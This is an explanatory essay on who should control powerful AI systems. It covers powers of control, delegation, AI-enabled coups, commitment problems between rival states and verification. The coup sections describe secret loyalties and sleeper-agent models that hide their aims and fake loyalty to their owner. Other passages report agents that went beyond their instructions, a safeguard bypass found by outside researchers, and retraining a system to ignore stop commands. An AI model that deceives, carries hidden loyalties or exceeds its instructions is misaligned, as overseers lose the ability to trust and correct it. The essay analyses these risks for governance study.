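# Who should control a powerful AI system when no government or company can be trusted with it

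## What it means to control a system that acts worldwide

A person or institution controls an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they can decide what it should do and rely on it to do so. Most of the strongest systems of 2026 belong to private companies, which train them, arrange for the computers they run on and sell access to them. Governments regulate these companies, but only within their own borders.

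Who controlled AI systems mattered less when they mostly answered questions. Companies now also build agents, AI systems that are given a goal and pursue it by running programs, sending messages and operating other software. An agent with enough skill and access could affect power grids, banks and armed forces in many countries at once. Who should control such an agent is a question for AI governance, the field that deals with the rules and institutions for building and using AI. The question is hard to settle because every candidate is someone's rival, supplier or ruler.

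### A company and two rival states

Suppose a company, C, has an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in the software of power, water and banking networks in every country. The system could also use those flaws to break into the networks and shut them down. Two rival states, A and B, both depend on the system.

Some of this control already exists. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too dangerous to release widely, so that they could search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power and water. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more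 than 100 million people. States without access also had an interest in the model. Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the software in which Mythos found flaws, but China had no access to it, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report from that April. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times but had no access either.

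Then, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for measuring dangerous abilities. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out, a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human help.
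- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when a user supplies only a general aim.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI made the judgement itself, against a threshold it wrote. The judgement was firmer than the company's statement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule the level out. Astra has the skill to carry out such attacks but lacks the reach of C's system, which has a standing place inside everyone's networks. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers.

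### Five powers

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. They distinguish whoever sets the goal from the system that pursues it, and they insist that control always belongs to someone in particular, at some particular level. They also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. State B, for example, wants clean water and gets it while C's system works. If C withdraws the service and B has no replacement, B may lose control of its water supply even though no machine has rebelled and nobody has attacked.

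So B's control over its water depends on somebody else's control over the system. Control over the system consists of five powers: setting its goals, giving it orders, altering it, stopping it, and holding the machines it runs on.

Setting an AI system's goals means deciding what it is for and what it must never do, while giving it orders means using it within those limits. Commercial AI already separates the two. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a hierarchy of instructions in which the model's maker sets base rules that nobody below can override, followed by the businesses that build on the model and then the person typing. Those who set the limits and those who give the orders can disagree, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did over whether Anthropic could restrict military use beyond what the law requires. Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous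 weapons, while the Pentagon called those terms nebulous and wanted assurance that it could use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Altering a system means retraining it or changing the software around it. This is the most far-reaching power, because whoever can retrain a system can replace its goals and train it to ignore a stop command. Outsiders may not notice the change. If C's engineers altered the system overnight, the operator of a waterworks in B would see the same screen in the morning.

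The power to stop an AI system depends on two kinds of control, which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Who Can Say No?*. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or halt the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should halt. A stop switch is of little use if the only person allowed to press it learns of the problem a day late. If an action cannot be undone, the system has to be stopped before it acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are now divided between groups with no structure to connect them, since companies build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can examine them and warn.

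The last power belongs to whoever controls the data centres, network links and electricity supply. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats operational command of these as a distinct form of sovereignty and argues that it matters more as systems grow and energy runs short. Whoever has this command can cut off the electricity. If security is poor, they can perhaps also copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, which would give them all the other powers over that copy.

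An episode from June 2026 shows several of these powers divided among different parties. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government put both models under export controls because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government could force a suspension, but Anthropic could still change the safeguards, and it trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Customers, who had been instructing the models, could only wait. Amazon, which had found the flaw, was also one of three companies whose cloud services gave customers access to Fable 5.

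On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still working with officials on access for other partners, domestic and foreign. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Suppose C has its offices in A, and A's government issues a similar order. A's power stations get their repairs back first, while B's wait for A's permission. B is worse off even though A has only stopped the system, without giving it orders or changing it. A stop can do as much damage as an attack to those who depend on the system, although people tend to describe an off switch as a power that anyone could hold without harm.

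### Deciding and doing

Authority is the right to decide what happens, and execution is carrying out that decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task, which raises the question of who answers for the result. They start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hands work to an agent who acts on its behalf but may have different motives.

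Suppose C's system finds a flaw in the software of a dam in B, and repairing it means taking the turbines offline for an hour. The same repair could come about in three ways. The system could report the flaw and leave the choice to the dam's engineer. Under delegated execution, people set the rules or goals, and the system carries them out without asking for approval of each act. It could then repair the dam at once under a rule that B's ministry has approved, such as "no interruption longer than two hours, and none in winter". Under delegated authority, the system itself would weigh the risk of an attack against the harm of an hour without power and decide, and no official could routinely overrule it.

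Loose wording is one reason the line between the two blurs in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents have to interpret vague requests, so users who hand over a task also hand over much of the authority on how to do it. For example, a system told to "keep the water running" may have to choose which district loses water during an attack.

A mandate, the text or set of goals that fixes what the system may and must do, is meant to prevent this. In the theory of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a principal transfers a limited capacity to decide and act and keeps whatever authority the mandate reserves. The theory also requires that an agent pass on no more authority than it has, so C's system may not give a helper program permissions that it lacks itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) urges assessors to look at both what a system is permitted to do and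 what it is able to do, because its technical access can exceed its authorisation and written limits bind only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. C's system may have permission only to make repairs, but the access it needs for them is enough to open the sluices.

Having a person approve every act is hard because there are so many. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. An engineer with a queue that long will start to approve items without checking them properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates routine approval without real scrutiny as limited protection, and adds that reviewers need competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues offer a more workable criterion, based on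 whether an act can be undone. Under that criterion, B might let the system install a patch that an engineer can remove the next morning, but require its own officials to make any decision to halt a bank's payments.

### Why nobody trusts the holder

B may distrust C, or A, for any of three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Bad motives are the familiar danger. C's director might blackmail a government, or A's leaders might seize the system and use it against B, or against their own parliament in an AI-enabled coup. The natural remedy is to require someone else's consent for the dangerous acts.

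Control of an AI system can fail through incompetence, without anyone intending harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, when their agents had already gone well beyond their instructions. Requiring more signatures does little to prevent this kind of failure unless the extra signatories understand what they are signing. Five ministers who cannot read the system's logs are slower than one and no better as a check.

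The remaining reason applies even if C is honest and competent. C's system has to map B's networks to repair them, and an attacker would start the same way. OpenAI describes such models as able both to strengthen defences and to enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. B therefore cannot infer C's purpose from its conduct. It also cannot easily measure what C's system can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. They fear a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety look to its rival like preparations for attack. Appointing a perfectly trustworthy director at C would not help, because B would have no way to know that the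 director was trustworthy. Evidence that B can check for itself would help, as would an arrangement under which B does not have to take anyone's word.

All three reasons concern distrust of people, not of the machine. OpenAI separates the two in its plans for Astra, with one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against unauthorised acts by the model. Making the system more trustworthy does not settle who should command it. It may even make that question more important, because the more faithfully a system obeys, the more its actions depend on who gives the orders.

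### Six arrangements

A, B and C could distribute the five powers in many ways, most of them variants or mixtures of these:

- Under sole control, one government, company or person can direct the system without anyone else's consent, which is C's position at the outset.
- Under a joint institution, several states run one system through a body that they own together, much as OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) imagined a project set up by major governments that existing efforts would join.
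- With several rival systems, A and B each have one of their own, so that neither depends on the other's goodwill for repairs or for defence.
- With divided keys, the system acts or changes only if enough separate keyholders agree, usually by a threshold rule that requires at least k out of n.
- An agent bound by a text obeys its owner except where an order would breach an agreed document, and where the owner is a state and the document a designated treaty the name for it is treaty-following AI.
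- Under delegated authority, the system itself decides what to do within its mandate, and no person can overrule it as a matter of course.

The joint institution and the divided keys are both forms of shared control, in which nobody can direct or change the system without the consent of several parties. Members of an institution appoint a staff and must accept what it does between meetings, whereas keyholders give or refuse consent directly, each time the rule requires it. An agent bound by a text needs nobody's consent from day to day. B would have no vote or key, only the assurance that certain orders from A will fail, and B could rely on that assurance only as far as B had grounds to believe that nobody had altered the agent.

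## The case against leaving it to one government or company

Company C begins with sole control of a system on which two rival states depend. The main argument against leaving it there, or against handing it to A or B instead, has five steps:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Sufficiently capable AI workers and soldiers would remove that need.
3. Whoever alone commands such workers and soldiers could act without anyone's consent.
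4. The existing checks are too weak or too slow to prevent this.
5. So no single government, company or person should have sole control.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Evidence could overturn any of the argument's first four steps. The fifth is a judgement, and it assumes that some other arrangement would be less dangerous than sole control, which the first four do not establish.

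### Why rulers need helpers

Even a dictator needs a great many soldiers, civil servants and workers to be willing to do their jobs. Davidson gives the example of Ghana in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, where Daniel Filan interviews him. Officers there took power by force, but so many parts of society were dissatisfied that the officers could not govern well, and they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic regime.

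This check has often failed. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince each of them that the others have already given in. Plotters capture radio stations to do this. A tenth of the army can prevail if the rest cannot find out what their comrades think. So a ruler can succeed without people's consent, as long as they do not resist. Even this lack of resistance is hard to obtain in a mature democracy, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution and military coups are very rare. The need for helpers therefore limits rulers everywhere, but far more tightly in some countries than in others.

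The second step is Forethought's forecast of AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyber offence, and of robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its report says that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI, and cites a rough estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1. Progress is uneven. OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level of cyber capability less than a year and a half after the report came out, but the robot soldiers are still hypothetical. Davidson expects skill at political strategy to arrive later than skill at coding or mathematics, because it is harder to give a model quick, automatic feedback on whether a political plan worked.

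However, a plotter would not need to replace everyone. Davidson told AXRP that having 10% of military systems secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots should stand still when in doubt therefore favours whoever moves first, even though it sounds cautious.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

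AI workers and soldiers would threaten a state only if the wrong people commanded them. Forethought identifies three ways that could happen.

The simplest is open loyalty to the head of an institution. In one scenario, a country buys robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point. Many people would press for robots that put the law first, but leaders have authority and can push hard for obedience. It is also difficult to specify what a robot should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

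A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone puts into an AI system so that it serves them against its stated principals. C's director might replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to build a secret loyalty to him into the next version. Each version would pass the loyalty on, until A's army bought weapons that C's system had designed. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025 the report described such deception as basic and easy to discover, and said it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. The report forecast that this would become easier as models grow more sophisticated and as AI takes over AI research, leaving fewer people to notice.

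The third way is exclusive access to capabilities that others lack. Rising costs, AI that speeds up its own development, and governments that merge projects for security could all reduce the number of leading developers. Within a developer, ordinary staff may lose access to the most dangerous capabilities while the chief executive or a head of state can still demand it. In a mild case of exclusive access, Anthropic chose the first organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview and so decided whose networks got repaired first.

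The report's authors trace five routes from these conditions to a seizure of power.

| Route | How it would work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A leader orders military robots to act against the constitution, and they obey | Armed forces with AI that puts the leader above the law |
| Secret loyalty | Military robots turn out to serve an outsider, such as a developer's chief executive | Compromised systems that passed the army's tests |
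| Hacking | A small group disables some military systems and takes over others | Widely deployed autonomous weapons, and far better cyber skills than the defenders have |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private army, with no workers who might talk | A large lead in military research and industry |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI helps with propaganda, surveillance, strategy and legal loopholes | Much stronger AI than opponents can use |

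Presidents and company directors are not equally well placed to use AI to seize power. A president can openly demand loyal robots and claim a legal right to them. A director has exclusive access almost by default but has to hide any loyalty built into the AI, which Davidson told the AXRP podcast might prove too hard. Someone could invent a new test years later and use it to detect the loyalty in a stored copy of the model. The plotters would also have to carry the loyalty from a general model into hundreds of specialised military systems, which the army's own engineers would inspect. Davidson is more worried about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders he thinks have already completed half the steps.

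A company also operates under a state that can use the police against it. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to suspend two models within days of their release. The third step therefore applies better to a government than to a company, at least until a company has forces that the state cannot match.

### The plotter who has to trust the machine

Filan objected that secret loyalties are risky even for the person they are meant to serve. Suppose C's director succeeds in making the system secretly loyal to him. He now knows that it can hide its aims from expert inspectors, so it may be faking its loyalty to him too. Even if he is 95% sure that it is loyal, he runs a 5% risk of handing power to the system, and as the head of a large AI company he already has a comfortable life that he could lose.

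Davidson replied that a system able to deceive would not necessarily be inclined to. It would pass the auditors' tests because the company had taught it how, and the company could keep harder tests that the system had never seen. Any company willing to release the system would already have accepted some risk that it had hidden aims. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would have to spread the system through the armed forces faster than rival suppliers spread theirs, and that fear of the system would then make the plotter hesitate.

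The fear of losing power to their own AI deters only plotters who feel it. A president who wrongly believed his robots were loyal would stage the coup anyway, and might then lose power to them. His citizens would lose their say whether he or the robots ended up in charge. The deterrent also weakens as engineers get better at making AI do what its owner wants.

### Courts, voters and the government next door

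The best objection to the fourth step is that if A is a democracy, its government answers to courts, a legislature and voters. That accountability makes it a better holder of the system than C's director, and much better than an autocrat.

But elected leaders have removed such checks before. Political scientists call it an executive coup when a leader already in office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nothing restrains him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, so a president who has replaced those officials with AI loyal to him can ignore the rulings.

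Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be legal to program military robots to obey the president alone. He thinks this would violate the intent of the Constitution, whose drafters wanted to limit the president's control over the army, but they made no provision for robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text forbids this. Voters may also lose influence. States that live on oil revenue tend to neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them, and Forethought expects revenue from AI companies to have a similar effect.

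None of this helps B in any case. Its citizens do not vote in A's elections, and A's courts exist mainly to protect people in A. Even if A remained a model democracy for a century, B would still depend on a government it could neither elect nor remove.

### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

The fourth step also claims that the checks are too slow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this claim for the broadest check, governments' ability to restrain AI development if they decide they must. Barnett asks what would make one possible regime unworkable. Under that regime, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and verify one another's compliance.

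The regime relies on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, whereas a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Governments therefore have to act before a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Barnett counts models that could speed up the building of such a model as dangerous too. He describes four groups of developments that would defeat the regime:

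- Chips may spread too widely to trace, through smuggling, ordinary sales or secret military stockpiles, or states may find ways to fool the monitors.
- Better algorithms may let developers train dangerous models on small clusters. Estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls range from 3 to 60 times a year.
- Someone may train or release a dangerous model before the rules exist. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.
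- Politics may rule restraint out, because economies depend on AI, companies lobby against limits, rival states refuse inspectors or a war breaks out.

Barnett splits these groups into fifteen pathways and rates how reversible each would be. He gives five the worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. He rates four as reversible, including company influence and refusal of inspections. He sees no clear point of no return that governments could recognize in time, since nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore recommends cheap early measures, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and sharing information between the United States and China.

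The ratings are one author's judgements, without dates or probabilities. They also apply to a regime built on computing thresholds, and Barnett accepts that much of the monitoring would matter less to governments satisfied with legal liability or company reporting. Within those limits, the paper supports the fourth step, because a government that waits for proof of danger may be unable to act by the time it has that proof.

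Barnett's remedies are hard to reconcile with the fifth step, however. He wants chip-making to stay in a few places and chips to stay in a few large data centres, because that makes them easier to watch. Forethought suggests supporting AI development and chip supply in several countries, so that no one can dominate. Mutual inspection would ease the conflict between states, because neither A nor B would control the other's chips. Inside A, though, a plotter would have reason to seize the agency that oversaw every data centre.

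### A faster holder, or a kinder one

Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, though it accepts that a single project, with no rivals to race, could spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. A single project with a large lead would be the only body competent to check its own systems for secret loyalties, and that audit would be worthless if the systems already had such loyalties. No rival system would be strong enough to monitor them, and one hidden flaw could affect every ministry and military unit at once.

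Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals requires having few holders, but not only one. One proposal is to share them among several vetted bodies, such as auditors, government institutes and both branches of government, each of which watches how the others use them. This differs from letting many independent states and companies hold powerful systems, which has its own dangers. The need for speed is also a weaker argument for sole control than it seems. C's system can repair a dam at once under rules agreed beforehand, while changes to its goals can usually wait for a second signature. War is the hard case, because a slow decision may leave a country undefended, but war is also when a leader can most easily demand sole command.

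Another defence of sole control is that a decent holder could use the power to get through a dangerous period and then give it back. People have done this. George Washington resigned his command in 1783 after winning a war, but he returned it to a Congress that still existed. The officers in Ghana gave way because they needed the cooperation of people who disliked them. A holder with a complete AI workforce would need nobody's cooperation, so he would have no reason to give the power back except his character. Everyone else would have to judge that character in advance, and that of anyone who might succeed him, blackmail him or steal the system.

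Forethought sees some hope in the fact that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so today's leaders might accept limits that protect them from one another. It also suspects that many would-be rulers are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not work for years to create one. If so, imperfect safeguards could still prevent most attempts.

They propose three kinds:

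- Rules, in contracts and in the documents that set out how a model should behave, would require AI to obey the law and to refuse help with inserting secret loyalties. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and no one person could command enough robots for a coup.
- Technical measures would make the rules hold. Independent auditors would look for hidden aims with access to a model's internals, training data and code. Different teams would control different stages of development, and security would have to withstand the company's own executives. Developers would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others could detect later tampering.
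- Several bodies would share information and authority. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the strongest models can do, and governments and companies would each be able to veto especially dangerous projects.

A powerful leader could still remove many of these safeguards on the way to a coup. One reply is that no single person can cancel a contract term or a legislature's oversight, and that removing other safeguards would alarm people strong enough to object. This assumes those people are paying attention and can act together.

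### How the holders have behaved

In September 2017, when OpenAI was less than two years old, its founders argued by email about sole control of the company's technology under a for-profit structure that Elon Musk wanted to lead. The emails came out in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. OpenAI's aim, Sutskever wrote, was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Sutskever also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Sam Altman. The plan failed because Musk needed the researchers and they would not agree to it, and he left the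 board in February 2018. The emails show that people who feared a rival's sole control did not trust one another with it either, though messages from one negotiation, released in a lawsuit, cannot prove that anyone wanted to be a dictator.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision without the staff. Staff may not always side with the person at the top, and they would lose the power to decide such a dispute if AI did their work. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review in March 2024, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's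 conduct had not required his removal. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so the formal check remains.

Another safeguard is a company's promise to restrain itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows how little outsiders can rely on a promise that a company is free to rewrite. It is not evidence that Anthropic wants power, and a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. The change also gives some support to sole control, since a developer with no competitors would not have had this reason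 to drop the pledge.

The US government has also relied on voluntary promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a system for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, Newsday (2026) reported. Three months later the framework behind it was still confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Examining a model gives officials far less power than commanding it, but if only the executive branch sees the strongest models early, and does so in secret, it gains a little of the exclusive access that concerns Forethought.

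On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of control, listed in Business Standard's *US AI accord*: safeguards and monitoring during training and use, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* notes that the government gained no new power to fine a company or block a model.

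Officials and companies met again on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. The accord is too new to show whether self-policing works, but outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates. It mainly addresses models that escape their makers' control, for instance by breaking into other systems. An auditor who examines a model's aims might find a secret loyalty, but each company hires its own auditor. None of the four layers would stop a chief executive or a president from using an obedient model for his own ends.

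## Why rival powers cannot simply promise restraint

Rival states A and B could agree that whichever of them came to control C's system would use it only for repairs, or that neither would build anything stronger. Companies have made such promises and taken them back, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but a government can turn a company's promise into law. No higher authority can do the same to two powerful states.

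A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because nobody could hold one of them to it later. This can happen even when both sides know everything. In a conflict of interests, by contrast, both sides want the same thing, such as a strip of land, but they can still divide it or one can buy the other out. When the problem is a lack of information, an acceptable deal exists but the two sides miss it because each bluffs about its own strength or misjudges the other's, which better intelligence can fix.

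War destroys lives and property, so two states would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the fighting would give each of them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they so often fail to. One is that states have private information and motives to misrepresent it. The other is that they cannot commit to keeping an agreement, and his clearest case of this is preventive war. A state that expects to grow weaker attacks while it still can, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

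### Preventive war in numbers

Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit a year, such as the income from a shipping route. Both value next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the discount factor d is 0.9. Holding the prize for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − d) = 10. If they go to war, each side loses 1 unit of benefit, and the winner keeps the prize for ever.

A would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.6, so war now is worth p1/(1 − d) − 1 = 5 to A. B would win with probability 0.4, so the same war is worth 3 to B. Their total from war is 8 out of a possible 10, so a deal could leave both better off than fighting.

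If A waits, B can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year A would win a war with probability p2, so B would have to concede only what A could get by fighting then, p2/(1 − d) − 1. Today, peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2/(1 − d) − 1) to A. This is 5.5 if p2 stays at 0.6, so A keeps the peace, but only 1 if p2 falls to 0.1, so A attacks.

B would like to avoid this war, so it promises to give A half the prize every year from next year on, however strong B becomes. With p2 at 0.1, the possible outcomes are:

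| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5 | 3 |
| Peace, and B keeps its promise | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Peace, and B concedes only what it must | 1 | 9 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to war. But next year B will choose between half the prize, worth 5 by then, and all of it, worth 10. A could not punish B for taking everything, because a war would by then be worth nothing to A. A can foresee this today, so it attacks. Even if B is sincere, its promise would also have to bind whoever governs B in ten years.

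A would still attack even if it were the better negotiator. At best, it could bargain B down to 8, which is what B could get from a war next year. That would leave A with 2, so peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to A, well below the 5 it could get by attacking now.

The result depends on how far the balance shifts and how much each side loses from war. If B concedes only what it must, A would accept a fall in its chance of winning a war from 0.6 to about 0.54, but no further. If each side lost more than 5 from war, A would stay at peace even if its chance of winning fell to 0.1, and would accept whatever B left it.

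B could solve the problem by paying enough in advance, but here it has only one year's prize to hand over. It could also give up some of its growing strength or make its promise self-enforcing. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, and treaty-following AI is one design for this.

### Who gets command of C's system

Suppose A and B are rival powers, and C has agreed to hand its AI system over to B next year. A has the better army and, today, a 0.6 chance of winning a war. Once B controls the system, it could immediately black out A's power grid and disrupt its banks, which would cut A's chance of winning to 0.1. B promises to use the system only for repairs, but it cannot back this promise by removing the system's ability to attack, because repairs and attacks require the same knowledge of A's networks. A therefore has a reason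 to strike B or seize C's offices before the handover, even if it believes B's present leaders. B would have the same reason to act if C were about to hand the system to A.

People disagree about how much the balance would shift. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI which speeds up its own development could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly, perhaps by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They report that Fearon himself is sceptical, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it matters much. If the sceptics are right, A's chances would hardly change and peace would hold. But A's leaders have to act on what they believe about next year, and even an unfounded fear of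 a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. In the worked example, this is the case in which the harm from war is greater than 5. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out such a war, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be especially likely to take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan could add to the risk, because its status is already in dispute and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

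### What inspectors can prove

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, helps with a commitment problem only if it reveals a breach while the injured party can still respond. A needs to learn of a breach before A's chance of winning has fallen much below 0.54. An accurate report that B took full command last month would come too late for A to respond.

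Promises without inspection have a poor record among rivals. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then built up a large secret weapons programme. Western governments understood its scale only after some of its scientists defected. Nuclear treaties worked better, partly because inspectors could count missiles without learning how the warheads worked.

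Inspectors can count missiles, and the closest equivalent in AI is the chip, but Barnett's warnings about hidden copies and better algorithms apply to any count of chips. Even a perfect count could not show what B would order a finished model to do next week. Rendall and colleagues also question whether states would accept the monitoring that a limit on superintelligence would require.

Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. To show that C's system holds no plan to attack A's grid, B would have to let A's inspectors see which flaws the system has found and how it finds them. A could then copy the method and use it against B. The inspectors would also learn the layout and defences of B's data centres, which would help a saboteur. B therefore has good reason to refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promise, so A cannot tell from a refusal whether B is cheating.

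US policy already shows this conflict. The executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary examination of the strongest models, provides for a test of their cyber abilities. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the test is classified because publishing the threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's most expert tester of such models, to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. The US is unlikely to show Chinese inspectors information that it withholds from its own public.

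Sharing safety tests with a rival can reveal too much. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing. Narrower checks would also reveal less, though they would prove less too. For example, a sealed meter that reported only how much computing a data centre had used would give away less than an inspector reading code.

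### Sabotage instead of promises

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not depend on promises. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none makes the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

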